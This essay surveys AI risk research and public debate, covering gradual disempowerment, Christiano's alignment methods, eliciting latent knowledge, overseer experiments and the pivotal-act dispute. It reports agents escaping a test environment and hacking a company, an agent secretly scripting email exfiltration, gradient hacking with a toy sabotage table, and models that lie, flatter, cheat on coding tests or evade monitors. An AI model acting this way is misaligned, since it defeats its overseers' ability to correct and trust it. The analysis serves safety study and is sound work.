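# Mundane Responses and Unusual Scenarios in AI Risk Research and Public Communication

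## What counts as mundane and what counts as unusual

In debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), an unusual scenario is a possible course of events that has no close precedent and strikes most listeners as science fiction, such as machines taking control of human institutions. A mundane response is a remedy with familiar parts, such as a simple training method, an audit, a reporting rule or a treaty. Researchers disagree about how much to plan for unusual scenarios, and they and the campaigners who draw on their work also disagree about how openly to discuss them in public.

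Much of the research is called AI alignment, the work of making AI systems try to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained the idea to Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. In his account, a system that aims at what its user wants but fails through ignorance still counts as aligned, while a very able system whose aims conflict with its user's does not. More competence usually fixes errors caused by ignorance, but it makes a system with the wrong goal better at reaching that goal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, drew this contrast in a brief that Common Dreams quoted at length in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

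An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or will survive but permanently lose control over its future. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the open letter *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), many leading AI companies have said they aim to build it within the coming decade.

Anyone who takes these ideas seriously has to choose what to work on and what to say in public. In *Mundane solutions to exotic problems*, Christiano spends time on what he calls "exotic" problems, such as an AI system reasoning about its own training, but he expects his results to look boring because a simple method could turn a system's own exotic abilities to good purposes. Other people have planned around a pivotal act, which is a single large action, usually using powerful AI, that would move the world off a dangerous path.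 In public, a campaigner who wants a law on safety testing can cite fraud and hacking, or can tell legislators that machines might take over.

### From specialist forums to heads of government

For years the conversation was mostly among specialists. Christiano's post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical researchers, and the comments are about gradients and loss functions. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 demanding a pause in AI development, and some of the field's most eminent scientists travelled the world warning of extinction. The signatories of the 2025 statement went further and asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.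 There were over 800 of them, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Heads of government also called for controls in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Twenty-two presidents, prime ministers and other senior officials endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had launched the call, which asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared that institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to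 oversee AI development* (2026). Two days later the chief executives of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards. The United States opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and neither it nor China was represented among the 22. In November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had signed the call, still described the lack of global governance as an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

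### Four things the words can describe

People in this debate don't always say what they are calling "mundane" or "unusual". They may mean how a harm arises, how bad it is, the proposed remedy, or the language used to describe the harm. Whether one of these is unusual has very little bearing on whether the others are.

A harm can be mundane or unusual in the way it arises. Someone who uses AI to help develop a biological weapon is committing an old kind of crime with a new tool. An AI agent that starts on something nobody asked for is much less familiar. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but was not sure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* notes that the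 agent never ran the scripts and no email went out, so this unusual behaviour did no harm.

Severity is hard to define because it combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Christiano told Filan that he doesn't sharply separate existential risks from other risks, and instead thinks about the share of humanity's potential he expects to be lost. In 2021 he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average, counting the chance that nothing goes wrong. He put the loss close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as it could. People who hear only the first estimate will get a very different impression of his view from people who hear only the second.

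"Loss of control" has more than one definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people can't dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) is stricter, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped control for two days before engineers shut it down could meet the panel's definition but would probably not meet the report's. Yoshua Bengio is the report's first author and also co-chairs the panel, so the two definitions hardly represent rival camps. Still, one person can say that loss of control has already happened and another that it never has, and both can be right if they are using different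 definitions.

Remedies show most clearly how the four things can differ. Incident reporting is among the most mundane safety policies. An operator records what a system was supposed to do, which boundary it crossed, how staff contained it and what damage followed, and other organisations then compare the record with their own. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues for extending such records to near misses. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a reason for sharing them, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

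California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets up reporting of "critical safety incidents", as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists among those incidents loss of control of an advanced model causing death or injury, along with theft of a model's internal parameters. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed out that aviation and medicine learned to manage dangerous systems partly through such reporting, but warned that it may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor. That warning seems right, because reporting depends on people noticing and surviving a failure, and in the worst cases they might do neither.

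Wording also affects whether a danger sounds mundane or unusual. Christiano described the same danger to Filan in two ways. In one, an AI system wants paperclips, humanity wants to flourish, and the future ends up basically all paperclips. In the other, machines do most of the world's work, and it is as if every human being shared the planet with ten bad employees. Both involve very capable systems that want something other than what humans want, but only the second sounds like something a manager might worry about.

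| Case | How the harm arises | How bad | Remedy | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to develop biological weapons | Familiar: human misuse of a tool | Extreme | Familiar: an agreement banning such use, which Anthropic's chief executive proposed to the Security Council | Grave but conventional |
| AI systems escape human control for good | Unusual: a system pursues a goal nobody gave it | Extreme | Familiar: incident reporting and outside scrutiny | Technical, in the UN panel's brief |
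| An agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | Unusual | No harm | Familiar: public disclosure by the company | Technical |
| Companies build superintelligence they cannot control | Unusual | Extreme, possibly extinction | Familiar in form (a ban), very broad in reach | Stark, in the *Statement on Superintelligence* |

### A hard case: gradual disempowerment

Every remedy in the table takes a familiar form, even when the cause is strange. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the opposite case, in which ordinary decisions lead to an extreme outcome that familiar remedies may not prevent.

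They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons: people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, and firms need workers and customers, since payments for labour come to about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending to about 70%.

Suppose AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, so managers hand over more and more decisions. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, which reduces people's power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Households might even get richer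 for a while, which would hide their loss of influence. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they cannot regain that ability. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting against people, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked.

Permanent disempowerment is existential by definition, so its severity is easy to classify. Its cause is harder to classify, because each step looks like normal business but the whole path has no precedent, since every economy so far has depended on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the idea might sound implausible. I doubt any definition of "mundane" could settle whether to judge the cause by a single step or by the whole path.

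Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk whose causes look ordinary, but they doubt that ordinary remedies will be enough. They discuss familiar kinds of policy, such as heavier taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI systems owning assets, and expect these to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more profit a rule forbids, the harder companies will work to get round it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind countries that do not. Redistribution would also leave people who live on state payments dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want basic research into how a whole society of humans and AI systems could keep serving human interests, and they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

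Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down. Society therefore slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas history contains many strikes, political movements and reversals. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would, so Jedlička's objection still lowers confidence that the slide would go unopposed. The objection is less reassuring about the outcome, since Jedlička considers major social conflict a possible result.

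Christiano made a related point to Filan in 2021. His default picture was a world that drifts "off the rails" while people understand less and less of what is happening. He pictured it that way because he did not expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought, the same failure could look more like an outbreak of violent conflict. So how much a scenario resembles science fiction may depend partly on how people respond to it.

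### What people will discuss, and what they care about

The Overton window is the range of policies and claims that people can discuss publicly without others dismissing them as extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea to describe policies in the mid-1990s, while at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. In this account, politicians mostly back what voters already accept, and the window moves slowly as social norms change. The Mackinac Center gives the example of Prohibition, which was once US federal law but which virtually no politician would now revive.

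Because the model began with policies, it fits remedies better than scenarios. Mandatory testing can be well inside the window while a story about machines taking over is outside it. For example, the leaders' call of September 2026 asked for testing, reporting and human control without using the word "extinction".

Salience is how high people rank an issue among those they care about, which is separate from what they believe about it. Someone can think that AI might end humanity and still vote based on rents. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy describes a drop in salience after the 2023 letter, when people "moved on" and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. This is a podcast host's impression, not a poll finding, but it shows how an issue can fade without anyone refuting it.

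An advocate who speaks about AI risk may gain or lose credibility (whether listeners trust the speaker and the claim), attention (whether they notice the subject and keep it in mind) and action (whether anyone acts). Each can change without the others. The 2023 letter drew enormous attention, but no general pause followed. Johnson (2026), in *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race*, reported that in September 2026 US President Donald Trump was dismissing concerns about AI as a "hoax". Within days he was promising important discussions on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. The warnings had evidently not won his trust, but AI was on the agenda anyway.

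The leaders' call had credible signatories and wide press coverage. But as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it binds nobody, creates no agency and doesn't specify which technical thresholds would trigger a response. Governments would still have to negotiate all of that.

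## Can mundane training methods handle unusual failures?

Christiano wants alignment methods that keep working however capable AI becomes, in any situation he can imagine. His case in *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* for expecting such methods to be simple has four steps:

1. A strange failure needs a strange capability. For example, a model can't sabotage its own training unless it understands that training in remarkable detail.
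2. A simple training method could turn all of a model's capabilities, whatever they happen to be, to overseeing that model.
3. Oversight would then gain each strange capability when the model did, in time to prevent the strange failure.
4. So researchers can test their ideas on extreme cases and still end up with a simple method.

The first step seems right for failures that an AI system causes through its own cleverness. It doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, in which every system might do exactly what its owner asks, so that problem would need institutional remedies too. The second step is more doubtful, because nobody has yet shown that such a method exists.

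*My research methodology* describes how Christiano uses extreme cases to test training methods. He proposes a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method, so he can discard bad ideas without waiting for experiments. In one story, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms and never learns how atoms relate to the larger things people care about. He then realized this was impossible because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But a weaker version, in which the AI's concepts are alien to humans, was still plausible, so he went back to looking for a better method. He put the chance of finding one with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only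 experiments would matter.

### An overseer that knows what the model knows

Christiano's second step depends on what he calls epistemic competitiveness, meaning that the overseer can answer questions using all of the model's knowledge. Suppose a model writes a program and has identified a security hole in one line. If asked whether the program is safe, a competitive overseer would mention the hole, even if no human reviewer could have found it.

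"Epistemic competitiveness" has no settled definition. Readers of the post asked what it meant and guessed that it referred to "ascription universality", an idea from Christiano's earlier *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system has that property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano thought the right definition would depend on its use, and in the comments on the later post he still expected to return to the subject with a clearer idea of what the term means.

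### Gradient hacking

A neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, a program scores the network's outputs with a number called the loss, which is lower when the outputs are better. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. It can get stuck at a mediocre setting when reaching a much better one would require raising the loss first.

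Gradient hacking is when a model deliberately behaves in ways that steer its own training. Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* gives the example of a model with hidden aims that makes itself more brittle wherever training would change those aims. Christiano finds the idea troubling because it could work even if the loss scored every output correctly.

In a made-up example, training starts at setting A, where the model has hidden aims. Setting C is better at the task and has no hidden aims, but training can reach it only through setting B.

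| Parameter setting | Loss with no sabotage | Loss from behaviour alone, with sabotage | Loss set by an informed overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden aims | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B: hidden aims weakened | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C: no hidden aims | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without sabotage, the loss falls at each step and training reaches C. A gradient hacker deliberately gives bad answers whenever its parameters are at B, which raises the loss there to 0.60. Every move from A towards C now raises the loss, so training stays at A. The scoring is accurate throughout, because the answers at B really are bad.

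Christiano would instead ask the overseer what the loss should be for the current parameters. In ordinary training, the overseer's answer would be about the same as the usual score. Here, the overseer knows that the bad answers at B are a trick and that B leads somewhere better, because the model had to know both to carry out the trick. It so sets the loss at B to 0.20, and training continues to C. One reader took this to mean punishing the model for the attempt. Christiano replied that the overseer punishes nothing and only corrects a misleading score. He was less sure that a competitive overseer and normal training would be enough to discourage such attempts in the first place.

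The toy case is better read as a stress test than as a forecast, because it makes sabotage look easier than it probably is. The part of the model that produces the bad answers at B also raises the loss, so gradient descent will tend to weaken it. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) describes a researcher's failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, though the researcher allowed that someone more creative might have succeeded. Holden Karnofsky, in *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, also judged gradient hacking less likely than simpler kinds of deception, based mostly on a couple of conversations with Christiano.

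### Plans that stay invisible for generations

Christiano's other example is about harm that people can't perceive. He imagines humans without microscopes living alongside an AI that understands the microscopic world. Events there affect the humans, for example by influencing who gets cancer, but the effects look random to them. The AI could build up power in the microscopic world for generations while doing nothing visibly wrong, until that power determined what happened to everyone.

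If people could judge plans only by visible results, they would need forecasts reaching to a time when future humans had discovered microbes and could see what had gone wrong. The AI in the story can already predict that far ahead, unlikely as that seems for a system whose training gives it feedback within seconds, because it couldn't plan across generations unless its knowledge held up that far from its training. If the overseer's answers hold up equally well, people can ask it where the plan leads.

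This only works for harm that the AI foresees. An AI could also upset the microscopic world by accident, and then the overseer would have no hidden knowledge to draw on. Even when the AI plans the harm, the overseer has to report what it knows truthfully, and being able to forecast the harm doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Can anyone train such an overseer?

Christiano claims that if gradient hacking did come up, the main difficulty would more likely than not be one that researchers must solve for ordinary cases anyway. He doesn't claim to have shown that mundane training methods can handle unusual failures. He says it isn't clear whether his scheme for handling gradient hacking works, and guesses that the eventual algorithm will look quite different. He also concedes that a model's knowledge of itself might need special treatment, though he doubts it.

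In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained why the ordinary problem is hard. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system picks a series whose forecast looks good to people. Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might lose the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the picture.

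Suppose researchers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope its answers stay honest on hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal information into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

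The honest model and the human simulator give identical answers on easy cases, so the loss doesn't favour the honest one. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. In a hard case where the camera has been doctored, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Some researchers proposed extra tests to tell the two apart. ARC's *ELK prize results* counters some of these proposals with the example of a human simulator so scrambled that it does badly on the tests meant to expose it.

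Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their model of training, feedback can depend only on what developers observe. For example, an AI might receive measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and then be asked whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check the answer. An agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict can do just as well in training as one that reports its beliefs.

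The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce one anyway. It also doesn't cover methods that use information from inside the model. Still, it makes Christiano's standard of a method with no plausible failure story harder to meet, because training on behaviour alone always leaves at least a possible one.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard. According to one of its researchers, ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its parameters, without relying on samples of its output. This might reveal how often a model would do something catastrophic even if nobody had ever seen it happen. ARC also hopes to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons,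 as the doctored video does, but nobody has stated this goal as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set the work aside for now.

### What experiments have found

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging, though they address easier versions of the problem. Some use a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called oracles, to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In one test they fine-tuned (further trained) a model on biographical facts, then asked the oracle about facts that were not in the text the model was reading. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 14% with their full training data. The oracle evidently recovered some of what the model knew, but far from all of it. Part of the shortfall may come from the test,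 since the fine-tuned models' own knowledge of the facts seemed brittle.

An auditor would also want to know when to believe an oracle, but current oracles lack a reliable estimate of their own confidence, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. These blind spots are a serious fault in an auditing tool because an auditor could mistake them for a clean result.

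*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the experiment closest to Christiano's proposal. The researchers added an "observer" to an existing language model, Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares its parameters with the assistant that users talk to, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. Sometimes the observer had to predict a fact about the assistant's reply before seeing it. Other times it had to explain the style of a reply that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate. Later it had to predict how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. The researchers could check these answers against what the assistant did or what they had told it to do.

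They then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour it had not trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The observer averaged 0.907. A more capable outside model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, activation oracles scored 0.796, and asking the assistant directly scored 0.776. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and stuck to the claim when questioned, but the observer identified it as false.

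The researchers also trained two larger models on the same questions about Qwen, and these scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This is good evidence for part of Christiano's second step, because it suggests that an overseer gains an advantage from sharing the model's machinery. The method is also fairly mundane, since it uses ordinary fine-tuning followed by rewards for correct answers.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the observer reasoned before answering. Its score fell to 0.823, roughly level with an outside model that also reasoned. The coding test had only 40 cases. More importantly, the researchers already knew the right answer in every test. A direct translator and a human simulator would both do well under those conditions, so the results can't show which kind of overseer the training produced.

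*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another simple method to address this gap. During training, the model learns to tailor its responses to evaluators of varying quality. After training, operators ask for the response that would suit an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will generalize to being honest about things no real evaluator could check. It might instead generalize to satisfying an evaluator who is sharper than the real ones but can still be fooled.

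*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, citing work by OpenAI, notes that models' written reasoning appears to be getting harder to monitor as models become more capable. Better access to what happens inside them would therefore be especially useful now.

### What if abilities jump?

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares argues that methods like these will fail just when they matter most. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. One plan he criticises is very close to Christiano's. In that plan, developers train a second system to report a model's hidden knowledge as the model grows.

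Soares objects that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Human technology has advanced enormously while human genes have changed little, because people store knowledge in their culture. An AI that learned in a similar way could develop dangerous ideas that further training couldn't easily or quickly correct.

He also expects its concepts to become unreadable. He imagines someone who scans mammal brains throughout their evolution and has largely decoded vision when humans suddenly invent language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that keeps up with such a jump must itself be highly capable, and developers then have to keep it honest through the same jump.

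Christiano replied that researchers would update the reporter along with the model, rather than have a separate AI try to decode the model from outside. The task is therefore to find a good reporter after one small training step, given a good one before it. He said ARC already considers how a model's abilities could extend far beyond training, such as through long chains of deduction or trial and error after release, and whether a proposed method would keep up. He wanted Soares to give a concrete example of AI thinking that would defeat the approach. Another commenter answered that making the problem concrete might be the hard part, in which case ARC could spend years on the parts that are easy to describe.

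The observer experiment supports Christiano on one point, since an observer that shared the model's parameters did much better than one that studied the model from outside. But the model in that experiment made no sudden leap in ability. Soares's objection about culture is harder to answer. An observer that shares the assistant's parameters can also draw on whatever the assistant is reading, so it might keep track of knowledge the assistant picks up during a task. But it might not report that knowledge honestly, and a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to find out.

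A more practical reply to Soares is that engineers can usually try a method on small models first and watch how it behaves as models grow. This is an advantage of modern machine learning, but only while people can tell good results from bad ones. Once models make plans that people can't evaluate, the tests have the same problem as the diamond-in-the-vault example.

### Does "strange" sound like "unlikely"?

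Some readers also objected to Christiano's wording. He had originally described an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction as an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One commenter on *My research methodology* warned that newcomers would conclude that only some unusual extra code could cause such behavior, whereas the commenter thought it was the default result of any simple scheme anyone could currently write down.

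Christiano compared the failure to opening a malicious zip file that makes a computer record every keystroke. That may well happen if programmers take no precautions, but they should be able to prevent it by writing the software properly. He disagreed that deception was the default result of realistic attempts to build useful AI, though he said he spent much of his time telling machine-learning researchers to be more worried.

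Another commenter sided with Christiano, arguing by analogy that most conceivable bridge designs would fall down, yet few real bridges collapse the day they open. Someone replied that this depends on at least one person knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet has the equivalent knowledge in AI alignment.

The complaint about wording is fair. "Strange" means unfamiliar here, but readers can easily take it to mean improbable. Christiano himself expects exotic failures to stop feeling exotic by the time they are possible. He could call them failures that require abilities today's models lack without weakening his argument, and readers would more easily see that the danger grows as models improve.

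## One decisive act or many institutions acting together

Even a training method that works protects people only from AIs built by developers who use it. One careless company could still build a dangerous AI, however careful its rivals were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about AI risk, concluded that whoever first has a powerful AI under control must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a pivotal act.

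### The case for a single act

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" narrowly. Arbital's reference page *Pivotal act* reserves it for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The analogy is to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that ends in disaster. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but doesn't count. By this standard, curing cancer isn't pivotal, but copying fifty researchers into software and running them 10,000 times faster would be, because they could then work on alignment without hurrying.

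The definition is strict because almost anything can seem to help with AI risk if the chain of reasoning is long enough. Under a looser one, people could apply the term to whatever comfortable project they already wanted to do.

The argument for needing such an act appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It goes roughly like this:

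1. The necessary chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
3. A safe but weak AI doesn't help, because someone else will build a strong one.
4. So a careful developer must use a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.
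5. An AI that can do this is dangerous itself, so alignment has to work on it the first time.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means sending out tiny machines to destroy the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need, and he expected every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window.

Most of the political disagreement is about the second step. Yudkowsky says that an agreement among the strongest developers to hold back, which he doesn't rule out, would have to last while weaker and weaker groups became able to build AGI. Governments would need to keep extending the agreement to new parties, and a slow political process could easily fall behind.

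### What the intention does to a developer

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, criticised the idea in two posts in 2022. The first is about AI developers who plan to shut down their rivals by force, through hacking, destroying hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. He argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out.

The problems start with hiring, because the developer needs staff who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then don't want to work with them. As the team grows, its members no longer all know one another, and they grow suspicious of new recruits who doubt the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can intervene. Meanwhile, staff change jobs and news of the plan spreads. Rivals who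 think someone may attack their property, and perhaps hurt them too, have a reason to race harder and take more risks.

These are all predictions, since Critch had no example of a developer that had tried it, and he was glad that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to want to. But the prediction about rivals requires few assumptions about psychology. A company that learns that a competitor plans to destroy its computers will obviously try to get there first.

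Critch also thought the usual argument for pivotal acts was fallacious. He had heard dozens of people argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to safely build it allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause it. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted the premises after changing "the group allows" to "the world allows", but the conclusion then no longer follows, because someone else could stop the other projects. He thought a company close to AGI would probably have other startling capabilities first. It could demonstrate them to neutral, influential people who had thought them impossible, and those people could help bring in regulation.

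He accepted some drastic measures. He agreed that humanity should have some way to disable computers running an AI that has escaped, but he didn't want AI companies planning to build it.

Critch is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as stated. Yudkowsky could repair the argument by adding the premise that outsiders won't act in time even after they see the evidence, but that is a claim about politics that nobody can settle by logic.

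### Many hands, same change

The later post, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), keeps the goal of a large change of course but drops the idea that one actor should bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a worldwide network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory.

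Critch argued that the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. He also thought it would be more practical, because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else and no laboratory would need staff who think like villains. He admitted it would involve "a ton of coordination problems" and didn't promise that humanity would solve them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal only sounded gentler because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. His objection to the example is serious, because a remedy can have many participants and still be far from mundane. A network that can switch off any computer on Earth would give enormous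 power to whoever ran it.

The example also has a technical problem, which one commenter explained. Imprecise detectors would shut down everything if they were quick to fire and miss the rogue AI if they were slow. Precise detectors would need constant updates to keep up with new AI, and each update would give an attacker another way in.

Another commenter defended the search for decisive acts by distinguishing between being less likely to cause harm yourself and reducing harm overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked tests, which reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful developer that waits for many institutions to agree is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a less careful developer might cause one in the meantime. The commenter was willing to choose a process if it proved best, but didn't want to rule out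 acts before anyone had compared the options.

### Doubts about heroes

A more general reason to be suspicious of pivotal acts is that complicated systems seldom become safe through heroic interventions. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* made this objection and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

Rob Bensinger, defending the idea, answered that a rule of thumb like this gives no warning when an exception arises. If humanity faced a situation that only a decisive act could fix, he argued, people who relied on the rule would die. He also thought the lack of past examples was weak evidence, because AGI would be new and its effects would depend on facts about computing and engineering.

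The objector replied that the original claim was milder than that. Heroism sometimes works, but most safety comes from other sources. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody makes nuclear plants safe that way. Engineers add many layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread.

Bensinger is right that a general pattern can't rule out an exception. The pattern still matters as a starting point, because someone has to show that AGI is the exception, and novelty alone doesn't show that. Being wrong about this is also harmful, because a developer who mistakenly believes that only it can save the world will cause the distrust and racing that Critch described, and may attack people who posed no threat. AGI would be a real exception if a single uncontrolled project were enough to ruin everything.

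### If ten developers agree to stop

Suppose ten developers agree not to exceed some level of capability, and each has a 95% chance of complying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So even though each developer is very likely to comply, there is about a 40% chance that at least one won't. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

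The chance that all ten keep complying shrinks over time, which is Yudkowsky's worry about postponing the danger. If each year is independent and has the same odds, the chance that all ten comply for five years in a row is only about 8%.

Verification means finding out whether a developer is complying, and enforcement means being able to stop one that isn't. Suppose inspectors catch and stop four out of five violations before they do harm. Each developer's chance of an unstopped violation falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that no developer has one rises to about 90%. Inspectors with no power to stop violations would help only if the fear of exposure deterred them.

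Partial compliance can also be very valuable. Using invented numbers, the table shows how much it helps under two assumptions about what a violator can do. With these numbers, there is about a 91% chance that at least nine of the ten comply.

| Situation | Chance of no unstopped violation | Chance of catastrophe if each violator has a 10% chance of causing one | Chance of catastrophe if any violator is certain to cause one |
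|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and all ten go ahead | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Agreement, with each developer 95% reliable | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| Same agreement, but one violation makes all the others give up | 60% | 26% | 40% |
| Agreement with inspectors who stop four violations in five | 90% | 1% | 10% |

In the middle column of risks, an agreement that is broken 40% of the time still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 65% to 5%. In the last column, the same agreement leaves a 40% chance, which hardly anyone would accept. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Critch is about which column is closer to the truth.

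But a pivotal act also needs several things to go right. The developer's AI has to be aligned, the plan has to work, nobody can stop it first, and the people in charge mustn't abuse their new power. If each has an 88% chance, the chance of all four is again only about 60%. Yudkowsky would presumably put the chance of alignment far lower, since he thinks alignment is on course to fail.

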